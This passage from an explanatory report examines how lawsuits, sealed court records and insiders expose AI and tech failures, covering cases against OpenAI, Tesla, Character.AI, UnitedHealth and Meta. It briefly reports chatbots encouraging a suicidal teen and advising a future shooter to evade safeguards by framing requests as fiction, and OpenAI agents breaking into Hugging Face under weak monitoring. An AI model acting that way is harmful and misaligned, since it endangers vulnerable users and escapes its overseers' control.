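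On 1 July she also refused to seal papers from this dispute, though both the publishers and OpenAI had asked her to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that the papers contained "highly sensitive technological markers". OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended, with a few exceptions, on 26 September 2025.

The parties next disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. In July 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI produce a sample of conversations. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those. Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

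In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. The court had not ruled on that request by early September.

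The publishers' lawyers and experts could study the logs, but the public got only each side's account of them. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. The publishers stressed the copying of whole archives to build the products. Traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal comments were redacted in the public versions of the briefs.

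A less redacted version of the publishers' brief became public on 17 September. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, reported that it quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had written internally that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive". It also quoted Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who had described the alleged copying as perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

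These quotations became public about 33 months after the complaint. Only 13 days passed between the redacted brief and the unsealed one. Nearly all the delay came from getting the records out of the companies and into a filing that the judge would need to read.

Other material was still secret. In June 2026 the *Times* asked to add claims against Microsoft and filed 15 sealed exhibits in support. Stein refused in August, citing passages that the public could not read. On 29 September the publisher Bloomberg Industry Group asked to intervene and have the sealed material opened. Microsoft objected but the news publishers did not, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026). The court had not ruled by mid-October. The main request to seal exhibits from the summary judgment motions is not due until 13 January 2027, more than three years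 after the complaint.

### How much weight each kind of material deserves

A court file contains both guesses and proven facts, though news reports often call all of it "court documents". The invented clinic case, in which an AI assistant read pounds as kilograms and suggested overdoses of a blood thinner, shows the range. The table lists the material from weakest to strongest.

| Material | In the clinic case | What a reader can conclude |
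|---|---|---|
| Allegation "on information and belief" | The complaint claims that the developer knew about the error before anyone was hurt | The plaintiff suspects this and may have no direct evidence |
| Quotation chosen by one side | A brief quotes an engineer's message: "These doses could kill someone" | The engineer probably wrote the words, but their meaning depends on the rest of the message |
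| Full document | The whole conversation shows which version of the software the engineer was discussing and what colleagues replied | This is what the staff wrote at the time, though they may have been wrong |
| Sworn testimony | The engineer says under oath when the error came to light and who heard about it | The witness risks prosecution for lying and has faced the other side's questions, but may misremember or shade the truth |
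| Finding by a judge or jury | The jury finds that the developer knew of the error and failed to warn the clinics | Someone neutral has heard both sides and decided a disputed fact |

The order is only a guide. A message written on the day of an accident may be better evidence than an executive's memory of it three years later. Even a finding in a civil case usually means only that something is more likely true than not, and it covers only the questions the court had to decide.

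Many rulings that sound like findings of fact only decide whether a case can continue. When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, they have decided that the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. A judge who denies a company summary judgment has usually decided that a jury could reasonably side with the plaintiff. In 2004 a West Virginia judge ruled that the state's evidence against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, could convince a jury that the company's sales pitch was full of dangerous lies. Purdue settled almost immediately, so no jury decided the question.

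### How a true quotation can mislead

Suppose the clinic engineer's full message read: "These doses could kill someone. Good thing we caught it in the test version. Fixed this morning." A lawyer who quotes only the first sentence quotes accurately but makes evidence of careful testing look like evidence of recklessness. Lawyers can also select across documents. In a company with thousands of employees, someone will have predicted almost anything, and a lawyer can collect the gloomy predictions in a brief and leave out the rest.

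News coverage can distort a quotation further. Hecht, a Microsoft employee, had also called the copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) opened by presenting these words as the *Times*'s own allegation against OpenAI. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, by the technology writer Moren (2026), concluded from the same excerpts that "all the people at these companies knew exactly what they were doing". A few quotations from a few people, picked by their opponents, cannot support a claim about everyone at the companies, but they are good evidence that a senior OpenAI manager and a Microsoft scientist expressed these concerns.

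Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, reports disagreement about how much the excerpts prove, even on copyright. One consultant thinks Turley's words probably destroy OpenAI's main defence, while a lawyer thinks the documents are damaging but not decisive.

The other side can file the rest of the message, and at trial the rules of evidence let it insist that the jury see the omitted parts if fairness requires it. It can also submit a sworn statement from the person who wrote the message, question the opponent's witnesses, or ask how the opponent produced an exhibit. For example, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the *Times*'s exhibit of copied articles and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it. Such an exhibit is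 much weaker evidence if it took thousands of failed attempts to produce the successful ones it shows.

A company may have to publish more of its own records to put a quotation in context, which it may be reluctant to do. Its silence therefore isn't proof that the quotation was fair. But a company that has the full document and asks the court to keep it sealed has a weak basis for complaining that people have seen only part of it.

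### How often courts keep evidence secret

For an investigation of court secrecy published in 2019, Reuters reporters used machine learning to examine 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. They found that judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65% of the product-liability cases, in which people claim that a defective product hurt them.

Levine, Girion and two colleagues then reviewed by hand the 115 largest groups of federal product-liability suits from the previous 20 years. Each group put similar claims before one judge, and together they contained nearly 250,000 suits over drugs, cars, medical devices and other products. In about half of the groups, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety. In 85% of the cases where the reporters found such sealed evidence, the judge gave no explanation. In at least 31 of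 the 115 groups, judges had sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence.

Sealing court records can hide a danger from the public for years, as happened after West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001. The judge relied on Purdue's internal documents in his 2004 ruling but kept them sealed because, he told Reuters, both sides asked him to. The documents showed that OxyContin often wore off well before the 12 hours that Purdue advertised, which exposed patients to withdrawal. They became public only in 2016, through a leak to the *Los Angeles Times*. By Reuters' count, 245,000 people had died of overdoses in the meantime.

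Reuters doesn't show how many of those people earlier publication would have saved, and nobody could calculate the number with confidence. Purdue says it gave the drug regulator all the information the agency required. The reporters also had to infer the contents of many sealed documents from public descriptions. Their evidence is much stronger on how routinely judges seal safety information than on how many deaths resulted.

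Engstrom and colleagues looked for sealed documents in more than two million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. About 3% of the cases had any sealed document, rising to 10% among those that reached summary judgment. These figures are far below Reuters' 65%, but they cover every kind of civil case. Part of the gap may be because product-liability suits often end up in large groups, where one sealing order can apply to thousands of suits.

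Judges granted about 90% of motions to seal, and the other side contested only about one in 14. The rate could be high because lawyers ask only when they have good reasons, so the researchers also read more than 600 orders. About half cited no legal test. Among those that did, the most common was "good cause", which is usually the wrong test for filed documents. Only 3% contained a specific finding of fact. This is good evidence that judges were approving requests with little scrutiny, although practice may have changed since. Protective orders get no more scrutiny. According to the Stanford interview, judges granted at least 95% of those that both sides had agreed on.

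None of this research concerns AI companies, and Wang's refusal to seal the papers about ChatGPT's logs shows that judges sometimes reject requests to seal records. The public can then learn things that no company would have volunteered. In 2014 a Missouri judge refused to seal documents showing that the gun maker Remington had known since the late 1940s about a defective rifle trigger. By then, nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the trigger, and Remington recalled the rifles.

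A settlement can also make records public if the plaintiffs insist on it. The proposed $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, would require the company to publish more than 30 million documents, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive.

### Regulators and public inquiries outside the US

Few countries give private plaintiffs discovery rights as broad as those in the US, so getting internal records elsewhere depends more on public bodies. European and British regulators can compel companies to hand over documents without suing them. They generally keep these documents confidential and publish only a decision or a summary, which may be reliable, but outsiders can check little of the evidence behind it.

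A public inquiry is more open than a lawsuit. In Britain and Australia, an inquiry with legal powers can compel documents and sworn testimony, and it usually hears witnesses in public. An Australian royal commission investigated Robodebt this way in 2022 and 2023. Robodebt was an automated scheme through which the government had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Nobody can end an inquiry by paying the victims, and its purpose is to explain what happened, not to decide who owes whom money. But a government has to set one up, and usually does so only after the failure has become a scandal.

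## What have lawsuits revealed about AI failures?

By early September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Suits this recent mostly contain allegations. A few cases, against OpenAI and other companies, have gone far enough to show what lawsuits can add to public knowledge, and where they add less than the headlines suggest.

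### Tesla's missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

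McGee told the police at the scene that he had looked down and run the stop sign, so the obvious explanation was careless driving. Outsiders could not know what the car had detected, or what Tesla knew about how McGee used it. Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

Much of this came out in their lawsuit before the trial began. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom, sets out the facts that neither side materially disputed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot.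 Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on along two-lane county roads like this one.

Facts that both sides accept are about the most reliable evidence in a court file. The two sides fought harder over the "collision snapshot", the data the car had saved about the moments before impact. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which draws on reporting by the *Washington Post*, describes how the plaintiffs got it anyway. In 2024 they recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla advised them to switch the units on and see what was left. A hacker known as greentheonly, who salvages data from damaged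 Teslas and was advising the plaintiffs, warned them that this could destroy the evidence. The hacker worked from a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and found the data within minutes, along with proof that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla then admitted in court that it still had a copy.

Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and said it had no motive to hide evidence that helped its case. That may be true, since the data also supported Tesla's argument that McGee should have reacted. But the hacker used the same data to make a video that appears to show Autopilot plotting a path straight through the Tahoe, which a defendant would not want a jury to see. The verdict on the car's design doesn't explain why Tesla failed to produce the data.

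Discovery works only if the company finds its own records and hands them over. The plaintiffs were able to get the records another way because the police still had a second copy on the wrecked computer, and the plaintiffs knew someone who could read it. Most people who sue over an AI system will not have a computer like that to examine.

Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and failed to warn drivers of its limits. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the alleged design flaws were that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and that it did too little to check that they were paying attention. Bloom also found enough evidence that Tesla knew of dangers for the jury to consider punitive damages, as Bolado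 reported in *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (2025).

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. News reports give two different sums for the award because Tesla owes only part of the total damages. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025), jurors set the damages at $329 million, made up of $129 million to compensate the victims and $200 million to punish Tesla. Tesla owes about $243 million of this, which is a third of the compensation ($42.6 million) plus all of the punitive damages.

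The case could easily have ended without a trial. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement. If Tesla had accepted, the public would not have heard its witnesses cross-examined.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case was still pending in August. The attorneys general of those states want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

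Business groups make the fullest case for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for threats that weren't there. They say that punishing a company for leaving out features that hardly any car had will discourage it from adding safety features at all. These are serious arguments about what the law should demand of manufacturers. But even if Tesla wins the appeal, the car still detected the Tahoe and did not brake, and Tesla still had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts.

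### Conversations the families already had

People who sue over a chatbot may have the conversations as evidence. After Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of exchanges with ChatGPT, of which they printed more than 3,000 pages. The public first learned that a chatbot was involved that August, when his parents sued OpenAI and the *New York Times* reported on his death the same day.

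According to the parents' complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Anyone with the text could have counted these with a search function. The parents also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Those figures seem to come from inside OpenAI.

But the family filed the complaint before discovery. Elsewhere in it, the lawyers cite scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to check text and images for harmful content. The lawyers probably ran Adam's conversations through this tool themselves. If so, the 377 flags show that OpenAI had technology that could recognise the danger, but not that its live systems raised those flags at the time or that any employee saw them. Those questions matter most for establishing what OpenAI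 knew, and answering them requires the company's records.

The count of 1,275 is also hard to interpret, because a chatbot that keeps urging someone to call a suicide helpline will mention suicide often. The passages the family quoted are much stronger evidence than the totals. In some, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, and in another it offered to draft a suicide note.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before Adam's death. They pointed out that OpenAI had once instructed the model, in its guidelines, to refuse conversations about self-harm, but in a version from May 2024 instructed it to continue them. This evidence of a deliberate choice came from guidelines that OpenAI had published.

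OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safety measures, and that his parents had quoted selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides' accounts may be accurate, because a model could recommend a helpline 100 times and still say something terrible at critical moments. Readers would need the transcripts to judge how the two accounts fit together.

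The older case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, shows what can be lost when a suit ends early. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. She sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 and quoted the conversations in her complaint. Here too, most people first heard of the death through the lawsuit.

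Character.AI announced new safety measures for minors on the day Megan Garcia sued it, and a year later it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. In court, the company argued that free-speech law protected its chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of the case, and she let most of the claims go ahead.

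In January 2026 the parties told the court that they, along with families in several other states, had agreed in principle to settle. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the case as still in settlement talks in late April. The parties did not announce what the companies would pay or whether they would publish any records. The public knows a good deal about what the chatbot wrote to one boy because Garcia could supply the conversations herself. But the public does not know how many other children had similar conversations, what the company's own tests had found, or whether staff had raised concerns before he died, because those answers were in the company's files.

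### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother, then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff had debated whether to alert the police, and the company had decided not to.

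Journalists therefore revealed the central fact of the case, that OpenAI had seen a warning and not passed it on. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not telling the police about the first account.

Seven victims' families sued on 29 April, alleging that OpenAI's safety team had urged management to notify the police, not just debated doing so, and that management had refused. OpenAI has partly conceded the point, since according to Futurism it has argued that its leaders, unlike the worried safety staff, saw no imminent threat in the conversations. The families also alleged that the ban was ineffective because OpenAI's own instructions told banned users how to open a new account, and that Van Rootselaar had followed them.

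Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. They allege that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public relations and political work, or somebody under him, overruled the safety team, and that Altman approved the decision (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", so it may be only a suspicion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and lawyers who handle such cases report to him, and that public relations plays no role.

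The allegation, if true, would make the case more serious, because keeping quiet to protect a company's image is much worse than misjudging a threat, which may be a forgivable mistake. The emails and messages from June 2025 should show which happened, and discovery is the obvious way to get them. Until then, the claim about Lehane is unproven.

Journalists also got access to the conversations before the courts released them. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in two articles in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction, and had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

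OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law on stored communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them wholesale. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province, which is suing OpenAI, opposed it. She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages. The leaks to *Mother Jones* therefore weakened OpenAI's argument for secrecy in court.

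The ruling released less than the headlines implied. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains that Corley told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their briefs publicly on 8 December, with weapons instructions and third parties' names redacted. The complete logs, which the province had attached to its complaint, stayed under seal while the two sides worked out what to redact, so for the time being the public would see only the plaintiffs' excerpts of the conversations.

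In motions of 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of "selectively" quoting and characterising the conversations. It said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also disputed the claim that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier to get. According to OpenAI, she complained about the newer versions, said she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

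The objection is partly fair, since a few dozen appalling replies mean something different among so many refusals than they would alone. But OpenAI's totals are also selective. They leave out how often ChatGPT complied, and one compliant answer about a weapon could matter more than 1,000 refusals. Asking for forbidden material often enough to be refused 1,800 times is also a very strong warning sign, and OpenAI would have to explain why it did not notice the second account. The full logs would help settle the argument about context, but OpenAI had asked the judge to keep them from the public.

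The cases are at an early stage. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). In December it argued that it has no legal duty to warn the police, because it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. If a judge accepts that argument, the internal messages from June 2025 might never become public.

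### UnitedHealth's "90% error rate"

In March 2023 the health news site STAT reported that insurers were using an algorithm to decide when to stop paying for older patients' care. The tool, nH Predict, belongs to a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. It compares a patient with millions of earlier ones and estimates how long that patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. STAT later reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction.

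The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth that November. One of them, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks, and his family paid for about a year. Their complaint relied heavily on STAT's reporting and the patients' records. It also included the claim, often repeated since, that the nH Predict tool has a 90% error rate.

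The number refers only to denials that patients appealed. The families alleged that patients won more than 90% of these appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if an insurer issued 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and about 180 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.18% to nearly 100%. The real figure may well be high, because sick people in their eighties often lack the strength to appeal. But patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can't be used to estimate how many of the other denials were wrong.

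Measuring the algorithm's errors would require comparing its predictions with the time patients turned out to need, including patients whose care the insurer kept funding, so even a complete count of wrongful denials would not be enough. A successful appeal also does not necessarily mean the original prediction was wrong, because the patient may have won after a doctor sent in new records.

Appeals also often succeed across Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans involved in this case. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients won more than 80% of their appeals against denials of advance approval in 2022. This suggests a serious problem with denials generally, but not one that nH Predict alone could have caused. KFF also found that patients appealed about 10% of these denials, far more than the families' figure of 0.2%.

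UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said nH Predict guides staff and families on what care a patient may need, and that decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Discovery can therefore show how much the algorithm influenced coverage decisions. The families can win without proving how accurate it was, so the suit may never produce a reliable error rate.

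### Meta's companion chatbots

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, when few people were thinking about chatbots. By the time the case neared trial, Reuters had published leaked Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In January 2026, court filings made public some internal messages the state had obtained through discovery.

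Reuters reported that in early 2024 members of Meta's child-safety staff warned against letting companion chatbots engage in romantic role-play involving minors. Other employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted looser restrictions than staff had proposed and had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents to give a false picture.

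The leaked rules had shown what Meta permitted, and the court records added who had objected well before the public knew. The records are weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's own views, because employees who describe what the boss wants may misunderstand him or use his name to win an argument. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict concerned the platforms as a whole, so it shouldn't be read as a finding about the chatbots.

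### What a company knew, and how often it happened

Lawsuits usually come late. Before anyone sued, STAT had exposed nH Predict and the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed OpenAI's silence about Van Rootselaar. California sued over the attack on Hugging Face four months after it happened. The Raine and Garcia cases are exceptions because the families had evidence no reporter had seen.

Lawsuits are best at showing what a company knew and when. Tesla's record of 23 strikeouts and the warnings from Meta's child-safety staff are both evidence that a company's employees or computers had detected a problem before the public did. Lawyers have a legal reason to look for this evidence, since knowledge of a danger can turn an accident into negligence and justify punitive damages.

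The legal claim also limits what evidence a lawsuit produces. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and discovery produced unusually rich evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and the private journal of OpenAI's president became evidence. The material contains a great deal about who controlled OpenAI and why they fell out, but little about any product that malfunctioned or hurt someone, because Musk's claims did not depend on that.

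It is harder to establish what caused a harm than what a company knew. In *Benavides*, one of the plaintiffs' own experts admitted that she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have crashed at the same junction without using Autopilot. The cause is even less certain in a shooting or a suicide. The law professor Eric Goldman told Brumfiel that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear".

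Lawsuits are worst at showing how often a failure happens. The people who sue are not a random sample of users, and judges keep trials focused on what happened to the plaintiffs. Before the *Benavides* trial, Judge Bloom limited the evidence about other Autopilot crashes and excluded reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, according to Midpage's case summary (2025). Such limits are sensible for treating one defendant fairly, but they exclude much of what a researcher would want to know. The best estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning came from an OpenAI announcement, not from any of the suits against the company.

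Sometimes the company may not have the figure either. Particle News reports that a Tesla engineer admitted at the trial that the company kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, about three years after launch. Its summary gets the speed of McGee's car wrong, so its account of the admission needs checking against the transcript. If that account is right, no plaintiff could have obtained from Tesla's files a count of earlier Autopilot crashes.

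## What have insiders revealed, and what did it cost them?

Employees can know about a danger long before a court makes their company hand over its records. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, OpenAI's staff were debating whether to call the police about the shooter.

### Four ways to raise the alarm

An employee who thinks something is wrong can complain inside the company, report it to an authority, speak out publicly under their own name, or leak information anonymously.

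| What the insider does | What it can prove | Protection in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Complains to a manager or the board | The company received a warning on a certain date, though the public seldom sees it without a lawsuit or a leak | Varies by state, and mostly covers reports of lawbreaking |
| Reports to an authority | Little by itself, but the authority may be able to demand documents and testimony | The strongest of the four, though again mostly for reports of lawbreaking |
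| Speaks publicly under their own name | Someone with a known job holds this view, and readers can judge that person's expertise and motives | Little, and a confidentiality agreement may rule out the details |
| Leaks anonymously | A great deal if genuine documents come with the leak, otherwise only that somebody made the claim | Mainly the employer's ignorance of who did it |

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could make violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. He complained to his managers and then published an open letter, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. The television network CNBC entered similar requests and got the same kinds of picture, which supported his account. Few insiders'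 claims are so easy to test, because most concern records or unreleased models that outsiders cannot access.

Internal complaints usually come out late, if at all. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly defended the pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who took it from the *New York Times*. The members also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter.

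If the account is right, OpenAI's executives knew of a weakness in their testing before it mattered, a kind of fact that plaintiffs can spend years trying to prove. But the public has not seen the warnings, so it cannot tell how closely they matched what later went wrong.

Public statements get far more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same bill. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that other lawmakers called for new rules, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to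 appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify.

Coxon's main warning was a forecast and did not identify a failure that anyone could investigate. It deserves some weight because he had helped build these models, but the size of his audience is no evidence that he is right.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

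Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The news site Vox then revealed the agreements. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox responded by publishing company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. The signature does not prove that he had read them, but he should have known what he was signing.

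Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo had little legal protection, and as Sayidali and colleagues point out, press coverage made the company back down.

People who signed the agreements could neither criticise OpenAI nor explain why they were keeping quiet. Before May 2024, the silence of the many people who had left was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked that the company's models had no serious hidden problems. The agreements were not themselves an AI failure, and Kokotajlo did not expose one by refusing to sign.

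In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's staff agreements illegally discouraged employees from taking concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks they feared.

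The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

Like Kokotajlo's refusal, the letter did not reveal a particular failure. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, even though the company had just dropped its exit agreements. They evidently thought they could still face consequences for signing a fairly mild letter under their own names.

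### Dismissals that follow a warning

When a company dismisses someone who has raised concerns, it normally gives another reason, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason was decisive.

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person. Aschenbrenner later gave a different account, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said he had received a formal warning after raising worries about OpenAI's security with the board, and that the company later cited this when it fired him. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies.

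In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies the accusation.

The best-documented dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

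#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI immediately said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it added that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of clear violations, but did not describe them.

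OpenAI denied any retaliation, saying in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

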